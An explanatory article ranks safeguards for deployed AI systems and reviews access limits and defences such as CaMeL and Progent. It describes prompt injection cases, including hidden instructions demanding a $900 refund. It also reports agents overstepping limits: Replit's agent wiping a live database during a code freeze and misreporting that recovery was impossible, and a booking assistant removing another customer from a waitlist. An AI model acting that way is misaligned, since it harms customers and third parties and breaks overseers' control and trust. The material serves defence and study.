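# Which safeguards come first for a deployed AI system: ranking security, output checks, monitoring and human oversight by what is at stake

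## What has to be ranked, and why can it not all come first?

A production system is an AI system that real users or business processes depend on, as opposed to a trial. Its core is usually a large language model, a program that continues a text one fragment at a time. The model can fail, and so can the ordinary software around it, which collects the user's message, fetches documents, passes everything to the model and processes the text that comes back.

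Teams that run such systems do four kinds of work to limit the harm. Security limits who and what can reach the system, and what the system can reach and do. An output check, or output validation, automatically tests what the model produces before anyone sees it or any software acts on it. Monitoring, or observability, records what the system did and raises alerts based on those records. Human oversight is a person's power to approve, correct or stop what the system does. Hardening means making a system harder to break or misuse by removing weaknesses and unneeded access. Most hardening is security work, such as replacing a permanent password with one that expires when the job ends.

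Hardly anyone argues against security, output checks, monitoring or human oversight, but there are too many safeguards to put in place at once. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, contains more than a hundred recommended practices. A team of three engineers with a launch date will do some of them this month, some next year and some never. Which ones should come first depends on the deployment stakes, meaning how bad, how widespread and how hard to undo the harm would be if this system failed in this use.

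### Three deployments

Three invented systems show how much the stakes can vary.

| System | What it can read | What it can do | Who is hurt if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant | What an employee types or pastes in | Write internal drafts; it has no tools, and staff read every draft | Staff who rely on a wrong draft, and their employer |
| Account assistant | Customers' private records | Answer customers' questions; it cannot change a record | A customer whose details reach someone else, or who acts on a wrong answer |
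| Refund agent | Incoming email from anyone, and customer records | Issue refunds and change customer records | The company, which loses money, and customers whose records change wrongly, including some who never wrote in |

The same model could run all three. Natanzi and Tang (2026) note in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that an attacker's text that does nothing in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous where the model has write access to a database.

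The refund agent is an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through software tools, often many in a row. A tool is a function that other software offers, such as "look up this order" or "issue this refund". The model writes a structured line of text that names a tool and fills in the details. The surrounding program, rather than the model, then runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. The account assistant is a borderline case, because fetching a record is a kind of tool call but doesn't change anything.

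The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this advice rules out the refund agent, although one of the cautionary scenarios in their guide involves agents that handle billing and refunds. A team that builds one anyway has more reason than most to put its safety work in the right order.

### One request, from email to record

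Suppose a customer writes to the refund agent that a kettle arrived broken and she would like her $40 back.

Security measures apply before the model runs. The mail server rejects forged senders, and a rate limit stops any one sender from flooding the system. The program then retrieves the customer's order and the refund policy, and security at this step means controlling which records the lookup can return. Natanzi and Tang want that control applied before the search wherever possible, so that documents the user has no right to see cannot influence the results.

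The program now puts its own instructions, the email, the order and the policy into a single prompt, and the model writes a tool call with the refund command, the order number and the amount, $40. The tool call is only text until the program runs it, so an output check belongs before that step. A few lines of conventional code can check that the order exists, that it belongs to the sender, and that the refund is no larger than the price paid.

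If the call passes, it may still have to wait at an approval gate, where a person must consent before the action goes ahead. For example, the company might require a clerk to approve every refund above a fixed sum. The Australian Signals Directorate says designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

Then the payment software runs the refund, and security applies again because the agent's credential has its own limits. If the credential can only return money to the original card, up to the original price, it would block a wrong refund that had got past both the check and the clerk. The line between such a limit and an output check is blurry, but roughly, the check examines one proposal, while the limit holds for every proposal. Finally, the model writes a reply to the customer, and a second output check can search it for another person's address before it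 is sent.

Monitoring runs alongside all of this. Besides the conversation, Natanzi and Tang would log which documents the program retrieved, the details of each tool call, the policy software's decisions, any human approvals and the model version. If a planted document caused a bad refund, an investigator with only the email and the reply could not trace the refund to that document.

Most of these checkpoints don't apply to the drafting assistant. It makes no tool calls to test or hold for approval, and the employee who reads the draft already provides human oversight.

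### Prompt injection and least privilege

The customer's email might also contain a line, in white text on a white background, stating that the company owes her $900. If the model treats that line as an instruction, this is a prompt injection, in which text planted in what a model reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions. The outsider can be a user typing directly to the system. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the system and writes something that it will later read.

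*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve him for interview.

The title compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases, in which someone types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent that attack by fixing in advance which part of a query is command and which part is data, so that the database never runs the data. They can't do the same with a language model, because instructions and documents arrive as one stream of text and the model predicts what follows. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. Developers can make a successful attack less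 likely by marking outside content as data, training models to give their instructions priority, or running detectors. Blocking known phrases does little, since an attacker can keep rewording the request.

A team can control the damage. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. He also passes on a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to the level of any party whose text it processes. Anyone can send an email, so a refund agent that reads email should have only a stranger's privileges, which don't include issuing refunds. A company that keeps the refund tool breaks this rule and must compensate with checks, gates and limits on the tool itself.

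The more general principle is least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate describes ordinary ways to violate it, such as a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only the requesting user's. In another of its scenarios, an agent that installs software patches has broad write access to company machines. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agent can delete the logs because its permissions allow it; the request contains no hidden text or clever wording. If the agent had write access only to the patch folders, it could not delete the logs, however the model interpreted the request.

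### Preventing, noticing, recovering

Safeguards do three jobs, and a team that confuses them can spend its whole budget on one. In computer security, NIST (2024), the US standards institute, separates protecting (lowering the likelihood and impact of bad events) from detecting those events, and from responding and recovering, which contain the effects and restore what was damaged.

Security mainly prevents failures and limits the ones it cannot prevent. An output check prevents a failure when it blocks the output, but only detects it when it flags the output. Human oversight can prevent failures through an approval gate or correct them afterwards.

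Monitoring usually detects harm after it has happened. By the time the $900 refund appears in the log, the money has gone, and an alert can only help stop the next hundred. But David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an injection, so a run of failed tool calls can reveal an attack before it works, which helps only if somebody responds in time.

Recovery does not fall under any one of the four safeguards, because it needs a record of what happened, a person with the authority to put it right, and an action that can be undone. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant asked to book gym classes. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved, and could not reverse the removal. The harm fell on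 someone who was not using the assistant, and although a perfect log would have identified her to the gym, it would not have given her back her place.

The three deployments differ in how easily their mistakes can be undone. An employee can delete a bad draft. The company can sometimes recover a refund, and it can restore a customer record if it kept the old version. When the account assistant shows one customer another's records, the company cannot undo the disclosure, so protection depends almost entirely on preventing it.

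### Why the work needs an order

NIST states that the order of its functions implies neither sequence nor importance, and that organisations should address them concurrently. This is a good reason not to spend a year on prevention alone while keeping no logs. But organisations still have to decide how many days to give each safeguard before launch, and NIST itself expects them to set priorities among the outcomes. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* goes further and lists controls by how much risk each could remove, though RAND offers the list only as a starting point, because threats and existing controls differ between organisations.

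Some safeguards have to come first because others depend on them. An alert needs a log to draw on, and an approval gate needs software that can hold a tool call and show the clerk exactly what it will do. Output checks can also depend on monitoring. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that checks both the requests to its customer-facing agents and their final responses against a list of permitted purposes. After deployment, the system first monitored live traffic without blocking anything, and legitimate requests that the list had missed were added to it so that the check would not turn real customers away.

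The remaining reason is that safeguards have drawbacks every time they run, and delay is the easiest to measure. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) compares several ways of screening an agent's tool calls. A small classifier added 204 to 258 milliseconds and stopped only 8 to 10% of malicious calls. The fastest language-model judge took about 490 milliseconds and stopped 94 to 96%. Two checks in sequence wrongly blocked the fewest legitimate calls but took around three seconds. If the refund agent makes six tool calls per email, the single judge adds about three seconds and the sequence about eighteen. A customer in a live chat with the account assistant would notice such delays, but someone waiting for an email would not.

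A second drawback of safeguards is that they refuse legitimate requests. The smallest model that Pal and colleagues tried at Uber took 81 milliseconds but approved only 49 to 67% of legitimate requests. The model they deployed approved 99 to 100% in 95 milliseconds and let through 15% of a general set of attacks. A third model let through only 7% of those attacks, but they rejected it because it took 150 milliseconds and their limit was 100. Uber therefore accepted about twice as many missed attacks on that test set to save 55 milliseconds per check. That may well be sensible for a customer-facing assistant, but the trade-off would be different for a tool that pays out money. Other classifiers also struggle to catch attacks without refusing customers. Of the 18 safety classifiers that *TRACE* (2026) compares, some block large amounts of safe content, others mostly err by letting unsafe content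 through, and only a few come near a balance.

Human attention is also limited. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) criticises tools that can only label an action safe or unsafe, because they send every uncertain case to the user, who learns to approve the alerts without checking them. It proposes a classifier with three answers (execute, ask, refuse), so that fewer cases need a person. A company that sends all of the refund agent's $40 refunds to one clerk should expect the clerk to form the same habit and approve the $900 refund without checking it too.

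## What makes one deployment higher-stakes than another?

The stakes of a deployment depend on what its safeguards protect. If a bad refund goes through, the company loses $900. If an account assistant shows a customer's home address to a stranger, the harm depends on who the stranger is.

To compare the two, a team needs some measure of harm. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the institute's AI Risk Management Framework, defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. A deployment's stakes are roughly that magnitude. It makes sense to estimate stakes and probability separately, because a team can work out most of the consequences from the design but has little evidence about probability until the system has run for a while. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) suggests estimating likelihood from evidence such as past uses of similar systems, public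 incident reports and feedback from people outside the team, but a new kind of agent may have almost none of these.

### Seven components

The scores below run from 1 (least worrying) to 5 (most worrying). They are judgements about invented systems, and another team could reasonably set many of them a point higher or lower. They describe each system without its safeguards. Otherwise an approval gate would lower a system's score, and the lower score would become an argument for removing the gate.

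**Severity** is the harm to whoever suffers most from one plausible failure. A bad internal draft embarrasses someone (2). A wrong refund or a corrupted record costs money and takes an afternoon of phone calls to fix (3). A leaked address could help a violent former partner find a customer (4).

**People reached** means the number of people one fault could harm before somebody stops it. This can differ a lot from the number of users, and NIST points out that the people harmed are not always users. Each draft goes to one employee (1). The account assistant and the refund agent also deal with one customer at a time, but a faulty lookup or a planted instruction can repeat the same mistake all night (3 for both). *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents fail, gives the example of a loop that makes 10,000 unintended calls to other software.

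**Reversibility** separates the three systems most clearly. The drafting assistant scores 1 and the refund agent 3, while the account assistant scores 5 because nobody can undo a disclosure.

**Authority to act** is what the system can change without a person's help. The drafting assistant has none (1), the account assistant can only look things up (2), and the refund agent has considerable authority (4). An agent that can delete databases or install software would score 5.

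**Sensitivity of the data** matters even for a system that can only read. NIST suggests giving higher initial priority to systems trained on personal information, and the same reasoning applies to records a system looks up while running. The account assistant has the full private record (5), the refund agent has orders and addresses (4), and the drafting assistant has whatever staff paste in (2).

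**Exposure to outsiders' text** mostly raises the probability of a failure, but it also affects the stakes because it changes which failure happens. Accidental errors are untargeted and mostly minor, whereas an attacker who plants an instruction picks the most damaging action available. Anyone can email the refund agent (5), any customer with a login can type to the account assistant (3), and staff occasionally paste outside text into the drafting assistant (2).

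**Time to intervene** is the gap between the system's output and the harm. A draft has no effect until an employee uses it (1). A customer reads the account assistant's answer as it appears (5). The company may have a few hours to cancel a refund before the payment settles (4). Syed and colleagues would base the permissible delay before a human override on the fastest credible route to harm, so no single number suits every system. They also rate failures by how easily someone can detect them before they cause harm, which suggests that a team should count only the time left once someone could notice the problem.

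| Component | Drafting assistant | Account assistant | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| People reached | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Reversibility (5 = cannot be undone) | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Authority to act | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Sensitivity of the data | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Exposure to outsiders' text | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Time to intervene (5 = none) | 1 | 5 | 4 |

### Why an average misleads

The scores in each column are best kept separate rather than combined into one number. If a hospital adopts the drafting assistant and nurses use it to draft dosing instructions, severity and reversibility both rise to 5 because a wrong dose can kill. The other scores stay the same.

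| System | Average | Maximum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant | 1.4 | 2 | 8 |
| Drafting assistant, used for doses | 2.4 | 5 | 100 |
| Account assistant | 3.9 | 5 | 9,000 |
| Refund agent | 3.7 | 5 | 8,640 |

When the scores are averaged, the system that can kill a patient looks much less urgent than the one that refunds kettles, because the first system's low scores for authority, people reached and time to intervene offset the risk of a death.

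Multiplying the scores makes this worse, giving the hospital system 100 and the refund agent 8,640. Multiplication works for real quantities: a 1% yearly chance of losing $100,000 is an expected loss of $1,000 a year. But these scores only put things in order, so a severity of 4 is not twice a severity of 2, and the product depends on how the team numbers the grades. If the same five grades ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the refund agent would score 864 and the account assistant 768, reversing their order, and both versions of the drafting assistant would score zero.

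Taking the maximum does account for the risk of a fatal dose. But it also gives a 5 to a public poem generator with no tools, because strangers can type into it, and it gives the hospital system and the refund agent the same score.

A more sensible rule lets severity set the level and allows the other components to raise it but never lower it, so that low scores on those components cannot offset a possible death. For example, the team could add one point, up to a maximum of 5, when at least two other components score 4 or more. The drafting assistant then gets 2, the hospital version 5, the account assistant 5 and the refund agent 4. The threshold of two components is arbitrary, and a team may prefer another.

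The team should still keep the full column of scores, because the total doesn't show what work a system needs. The account assistant and the refund agent have similar totals, but they need different work because the account assistant scores worst on reversibility, data and time, while the refund agent scores worst on outsiders' text.

### How car engineers grade a hazard

Car makers have a more settled method. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, engineers grade each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, such as driving at speed on a wet road. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means fewer than nine in ten drivers could avoid the harm.

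A table in the standard converts the three grades into a safety level from A to D, with D the most demanding, or "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough. If no grade is zero, adding the digits gives the same result: 10 is D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM. A potentially fatal fault that occurs in a common situation and that few drivers could handle scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is D. If nearly every driver could handle it, controllability falls to C1, which lowers the total to 8 and the level to B.

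Adding works better here than in the seven-component table because the upper steps of exposure are roughly tenfold (under 1% of operating time, 1 to 10%, over 10%), so adding them amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities. The engineers also leave the chance that the part will break out of the grade. They grade the consequences first, and that grade determines how much work they must do to make the fault unlikely. The stakes of an AI deployment can likewise determine how much work must go into making failures unlikely.

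Controllability applies well to AI systems because it combines the time to intervene with whether a person could do anything useful in that time, but exposure applies poorly. A potentially fatal hazard with the rarest exposure and moderate controllability adds up to 6, which is only QM. That may be acceptable on the road, where wet weather and weak brakes coincide by chance, but an attacker waits for the right moment. Only one email in fifty thousand may contain hidden instructions, but somebody sends it on purpose, so its rarity is no reason to lower the refund agent's grade. ISO 26262 also counts only injuries to people, so it would give no weight to a leaked record or a stolen refund.

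### Four tiers for agents

Syed and colleagues skip the arithmetic and sort deployments by the likely consequences of failure.

| Tier | Consequence | Examples | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Irreversible harm | Healthcare, critical infrastructure, legal systems | Formal safety analysis, independent attack testing, and a person who can step in before harm becomes irreversible |
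| High | Significant but recoverable | Code deployment, hiring, management of financial accounts | Extensive structured testing and documented oversight |
| Moderate | Limited | Content generation, research assistance, scheduling | Standard evaluations and automated monitoring |
| Low | Easily verified | Information retrieval, drafting that a person reviews | Lightweight self-assessment |

The refund agent fits the High tier and the ordinary drafting assistant fits the Low tier. The account assistant is harder to place because it retrieves information, which is one of the Low examples, but a disclosure is irreversible, which is the definition of Critical. Syed and colleagues face a similar choice in their worked example, an agent that drafts clinical notes. They place it in the Critical tier, even though a physician reviews every note and the agent could count as reviewed drafting. That seems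 right, and it suggests that a team should go by the consequence and treat the examples as rough guides, which would put the account assistant near the top.

They also claim that problems arise when teams carry safeguards suited to Low-tier uses into High or Critical deployments, often because they deploy systems faster than they assess the risks. They give no figures for how often this happens, and nobody has tested their wider framework in practice. For example, a company that is happy with its drafting assistant might reuse the code for a refund agent. The drafting assistant was safe largely because an employee read every draft. Nobody reads the refund agent's output before the software acts on it, so the main safeguard is gone even though the code for checks and logs is the same.

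Once a team has its tiers, NIST's framework connects them to the budget. The *Core* calls for organisations to prioritise the treatment of risks by "impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods". The third item allows a team to fix a moderate problem this afternoon before starting on a worse one that will take a month, but it shouldn't become an excuse to fix only the easy problems. NIST's *Manage*, part of the framework's accompanying playbook, has "or" in place of "and", which taken literally would let a team rank by convenience alone. The explanation beneath that wording suggests otherwise, since it calls for more oversight and resources for more serious risks.

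NIST also says that if significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk. A hospital that finds wrong doses in its assistant's drafts should switch the assistant off before deciding whether to work on logging or output checks next. In less extreme cases, NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. The framework is voluntary, and NIST is now revising it.

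### When the law sets the tier

In the European Union, a team cannot always choose its system's tier. The AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, sorts systems mainly by purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk: unacceptable (which the Act bans), high, limited and minimal.

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. The first is that it is a product such as a medical device, toy or lift, or a safety component of one, and EU law already requires an outside body to assess that product. The second is that its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the listed areas include recruitment and workforce management, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and justice.

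High-risk status brings duties in all four kinds of safety work. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists record keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity among them, along with risk management, data governance, documentation and transparency. Record keeping is monitoring work, cybersecurity is security work, and output checks are one way to meet the accuracy duty. Article 14, as published on activeMind.legal, requires that the people overseeing the system be able to disregard or reverse an output and halt the system with a stop button or similar control. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what the system produces. A company with a high-risk system therefore can't skip one kind of work in favor of another, but it can choose which to build first.

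The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for the Annex III uses and from August 2027 for regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed both dates. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline*, a December 2026 note from the law firm William Fry, gives the same dates.

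Another delay is possible, but planning on one is risky. Late technical standards were one reason for the postponement, and only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated that month. But Legal 500 notes that legislators chose fixed dates that do not depend on the standards, and it advises companies not to expect an extension. It also describes an exemption for systems in use before the relevant date, which come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. That gives a team a reason to launch early and then change little, which is a bad incentive for safety work.

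As described, none of the three running examples is on the Annex III list. The refund agent falls outside the high-risk tier even though a stranger can prompt it to move money, while software that sorts CVs falls inside it even if it has no tools. Syed and colleagues explain that no article of the Act ties a risk tier to autonomy. Autonomy matters only after a system is classed as high-risk, when, as the law firm DLA Piper notes, oversight must be proportionate to the system's autonomy, risks and context. A legal tier is thus a minimum, and a system outside the high-risk tier may still have high stakes. Other duties may also apply to it. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, which affects both the account assistant and the refund agent's replies.

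A system can also become high-risk when its use changes. If the personnel department starts pasting CVs into the drafting assistant and asking for a ranking, the software is the same, but it is now used for recruitment, which is on the high-risk list. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company that changes a system's purpose in this way may take on the duties of its provider, the party responsible for the design under the Act. The system may still be high-risk if a manager makes the final choice, because classification under the draft guidance depends on how much the system actually influences the decision, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026).

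Exceptions exist for minor roles, such as a preparatory task. Under *Article 6 classification rules for high-risk AI systems*, a provider that relies on an exception must document its reasoning before launch and register the system. No exception covers a listed system that profiles people. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and lawyers were still calling them a draft in November 2026.

### Who assigns the score?

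All of these schemes depend on judgement, often by people with a launch date to meet. A product manager who knows that a rating of 4 means two more months of work has a reason to give a 3. The AI Act does not remove this problem, since the Commission's draft leaves the initial classification to the provider, under the supervision of national authorities. NIST warns that people can game or oversimplify measures of risk.

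Anyone can check in the configuration whether the refund agent reads email from strangers and whether its credential can edit records. Severity and the number of people reached are easier to underestimate, so a reviewer with only one hour should spend it on those two.

The reviewer should be someone who isn't responsible for meeting the launch date. NIST's *Core* calls for regular assessments that involve independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. Such a reviewer will know less about how the system works and may miss a failure that its engineers would spot, so the engineers can list the failures and the reviewer can score them.

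Another reply is to default to the higher tier whenever the scorers disagree, which puts the burden of proof on the person who wants less work. But if every system ends up in the top tier, the tiers no longer help anyone divide the budget, and NIST cautions that unrealistic expectations about risk can waste scarce resources. It would help if the team kept the higher tier until someone produced evidence for the lower one, and set a date to review that evidence.

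The most useful response may be to score the system again whenever its access grows. Syed and colleagues would repeat the evaluation after any change to the model, tools or policies. Suppose that six months after launch, someone gives the account assistant a tool for changing customers' email addresses because customers keep asking for it. Its authority score rises from 2 to 4, and an attacker who misuses the tool could redirect password resets and take over accounts. The old score is now wrong, even if everyone acted in good faith. The company can make re-scoring happen even under time pressure by refusing to issue the new credential until an outside reviewer has signed a new score.

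## How much harm do limits on access and permissions prevent?

Limits on access still work after a model goes wrong, whether because of an attacker, a badly written policy or bad luck. Several studies, mostly in simulated banks and offices, have measured how many attacks these limits stop and how much useful work they prevent.

### How the limits work

One limit applies the user's own permissions before the system retrieves anything. Suppose a customer logs in to the account assistant and asks about her last bill. The login service identifies her as customer 4417, and the program adds "customer 4417 only" to the database query. The model never writes that part of the query, so a customer who manipulates the model into requesting someone else's bill gets nothing back. A simpler design gives the assistant one account that can read every record and relies on the model to pick the right ones.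 Security engineers call a program in that position a confused deputy, because it has authority that the person asking lacks and can be tricked into using it for them.

Narrow, short-lived credentials do the same for actions. The program requests a new token for each case instead of storing a permanent password for the payment software. The token might allow one refund on one order, up to the price paid, for the next ten minutes, so a thief who finds it in a log the next day can't use it. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants each agent to have its own identity and only the credentials its task requires. The centre's May 2026 advice includes revoking any elevated access once the task is complete, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

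Sandboxing matters most for agents that run code. A sandbox is a closed environment, such as a small virtual machine, that contains only what the task needs. If it holds copies of the files, a script that deletes every file it can find leaves the originals intact. For the riskiest work, the centre recommends a disconnected environment with tools and information downloaded in advance, according to the technology news site DIGIT. The centre also warns that an agent may find weaknesses in the sandbox.

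A network allowlist contains the addresses the system may contact, and a firewall blocks the rest. The refund agent needs to contact the order database, the payment software, the mail server and the model's provider. It has no need to contact an unknown website, so the firewall can block every attempt, whatever caused it. But the mail server will deliver to anyone, so the company also has to limit who can receive the agent's emails.

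Finally, a policy check can stand between the model and its tools. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that each name a tool and set conditions on its inputs, and it refuses any call that matches no rule. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to work through a to-do list, which includes summarising her recent emails and posting the summary to her Slack account. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. The model attempts to do so, but no rule permits sending email, so Progent blocks the call and the agent goes on to post the summary.

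### One malicious email, with and without the limits

Suppose a customer writes to an AI refund agent to complain that his $40 kettle leaks. Below the complaint, he has added three instructions in white text, and the agent follows all of them.

| Planted instruction | With broad access | With the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $900 to a new bank account | The payment software sends the money | The credential allows at most $40, to the original card |
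| Put another customer's home address in the reply | The agent finds her record and emails her address to him | The lookup returns only the sender's own records |
| Upload the customer list to a website | The agent exports the list and sends it | The policy check refuses the export, and the firewall blocks the website |

The second row depends on knowing who sent the email. If the man can forge the other customer's address, the lookup will return her records. The company can protect her by sending replies only to the address on file, so the answer would go to her instead of him.

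Even with every limit in place, the man can get $40 back for a working kettle by saying it leaks, because the agent is there to refund customers for leaking kettles. But the limits reduce the most he can get by lying from $900 and somebody's home address to $40. If he tells a thousand other customers how he did it, a cap on total refunds per day limits what the company can lose before someone notices.

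### Why an instruction in the prompt is not an access limit

The company could instead write "never refund more than the customer paid" in the prompt. The model will often comply, but the payment software will run whatever call it receives.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often a model breaks such instructions with no attacker involved. They used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent has to follow a written policy, such as an airline's ban on changes to basic-economy bookings. In the airline tasks, 234 of the agent's 353 calls that changed something (66.3%) broke the policy. When a separate program enforced the same policy as rules, violations fell to 3 of 116 calls (2.6%). In the retail tasks, they fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

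The 66.3% rate came from an agent that used a fairly small open model, and a stronger one might follow the policy more often. The rate falls to 36.8% under a looser reading of the rule that customers must confirm changes. The three researchers were also testing their own system. Even so, it is hard to imagine a company accepting either rate for refunds.

The best-known real case is from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. According to his public posts, the agent ran commands that wiped the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives, and wrongly told him he could not restore it. He recovered the data with a rollback.

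The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and the agent still had permission to delete production data. If its credential had worked only on a separate development database, the same commands would have destroyed test data instead. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate development and production databases automatically.

### Three kinds of access that are dangerous together

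An attacker can steal private data through an AI system that has access to it, reads text from outsiders and can send data out. The attacker puts an instruction in the text, and the model follows it by fetching the data and sending it to the attacker. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, calls the combination of these three capabilities the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, but other kinds of harm remain possible.

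Teams can easily overlook a channel that sends data out of the company because it may not look like one. A web search or a support ticket can leak a customer's address just as an email can.

The refund agent has all three kinds of access by design. The company can't remove the outsiders' text, because the agent's job is to answer strangers' emails, but it can narrow the other two. If each lookup returns only the sender's records and each reply goes only to the address on file, an attacker can get only his own data. The drafting assistant starts with no outgoing channel, but a web-search tool would give it one and regularly bring in outsiders' text. A team should therefore check for all three kinds of access whenever someone proposes a new tool, even one that only reads.

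### What the tests found

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office software. In its 629 attack cases, researchers plant instructions in the emails, files and web pages that the agent reads. They count how often the agent carries out the attacker's goal and how many of the user's tasks it completes.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is the strictest of the prominent designs. It turns the user's request into a short program before the agent reads any outside text. A separate model with no tools then extracts values from the documents. CaMeL labels each value with its source and who may see it, and checks the labels before every tool call. A sentence planted in a document can change a value in the program but cannot add a step.

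Progent is more flexible. A model writes the initial rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Ordinary software then checks whether each change narrows or widens the agent's permissions, and any widening needs approval. In their main test, Shi and colleagues approved every widening automatically to imitate a careless user.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent in a small virtual machine, where a monitor checks every file change and network request that leaves the machine. The monitor allows or refuses the clear cases and holds the doubtful ones while the agent keeps working with a copy. Suppose a setup guide tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. The script could be normal or malicious, so the monitor holds it. If the script then runs and tries to send out the user's private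 key, the monitor can discard it as malicious before it reaches the real files.

Two other groups have tested these designs. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Progent on part of AgentDojo with a small open model. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 60 harder tasks in which the agent has to change its plan along the way, for instance because a checkout page requires it to log in first.

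| Design and test | Attacks that succeeded, without → with | Tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on AgentDojo (quoted by Narisetty and colleagues) | None with CaMeL | 84% → 77% |
| CaMeL on AgentDyn (Li and colleagues) | 37.8% → 0% | 53.3% → 0% |
| Progent on AgentDojo (Shi and colleagues) | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| Progent on part of AgentDojo (Narisetty and colleagues) | 25.8% → 4.2% | 45.2% → 27.1%, under attack |
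| Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks (Yu and colleagues) | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
| Progent on AgentDyn (Li and colleagues) | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 6.7% |
| NOMOS on AgentDojo's banking tasks (Yu and colleagues) | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| KAIROS on AgentDojo (Hempel and colleagues) | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% |

The rows come from tests with different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the designs. But successful attacks fell by more than four-fifths in every test that measured both rates, while the share of tasks completed ranged from zero to slightly more than before. On AgentDyn, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks, because it settles its plan before it reads anything and these tasks need a plan that changes. Progent's rule-writing model made mistakes with larger sets of tools, and these built up until it had blocked nearly every useful tool.

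The refund agent is an easier case because it follows the same steps every time: it reads an email, finds an order, decides, pays and replies. The company can therefore write the rules by hand once. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports that with correct rules fixed in advance, no attack succeeded in any of AgentDojo's four settings, even when the attacker knew about the defence and adapted to it. When a model chose the rules, the adaptive attacker succeeded in about 10% of banking scenarios.

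Another reason to write the refund agent's rules by hand is that its requests come from strangers, while CaMeL and Progent derive their limits from a trusted user's request. If a model wrote the rules from the kettle owner's email, he would influence them. Yu and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when they tested Progent. In twelve of the sixteen attacks that got through, the request was to pay a bill but didn't name the recipient's account, so the rules could not specify the correct one. Their own system took its rule from the bank's policy, which allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or already paid, and it refused every payment to the attacker's account.

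Many defences that only filter text fail against attackers who adapt to them. Checks outside the model may be harder to beat, because an attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules allow, but there is less evidence for this. Narisetty and colleagues point out that most published results use attacks fixed before the defence existed. Their own adaptive attack on Progent succeeded in 2.6% of cases, no more than the standard attack, but they tried only one design on a weak model and say a stronger attack might still work.

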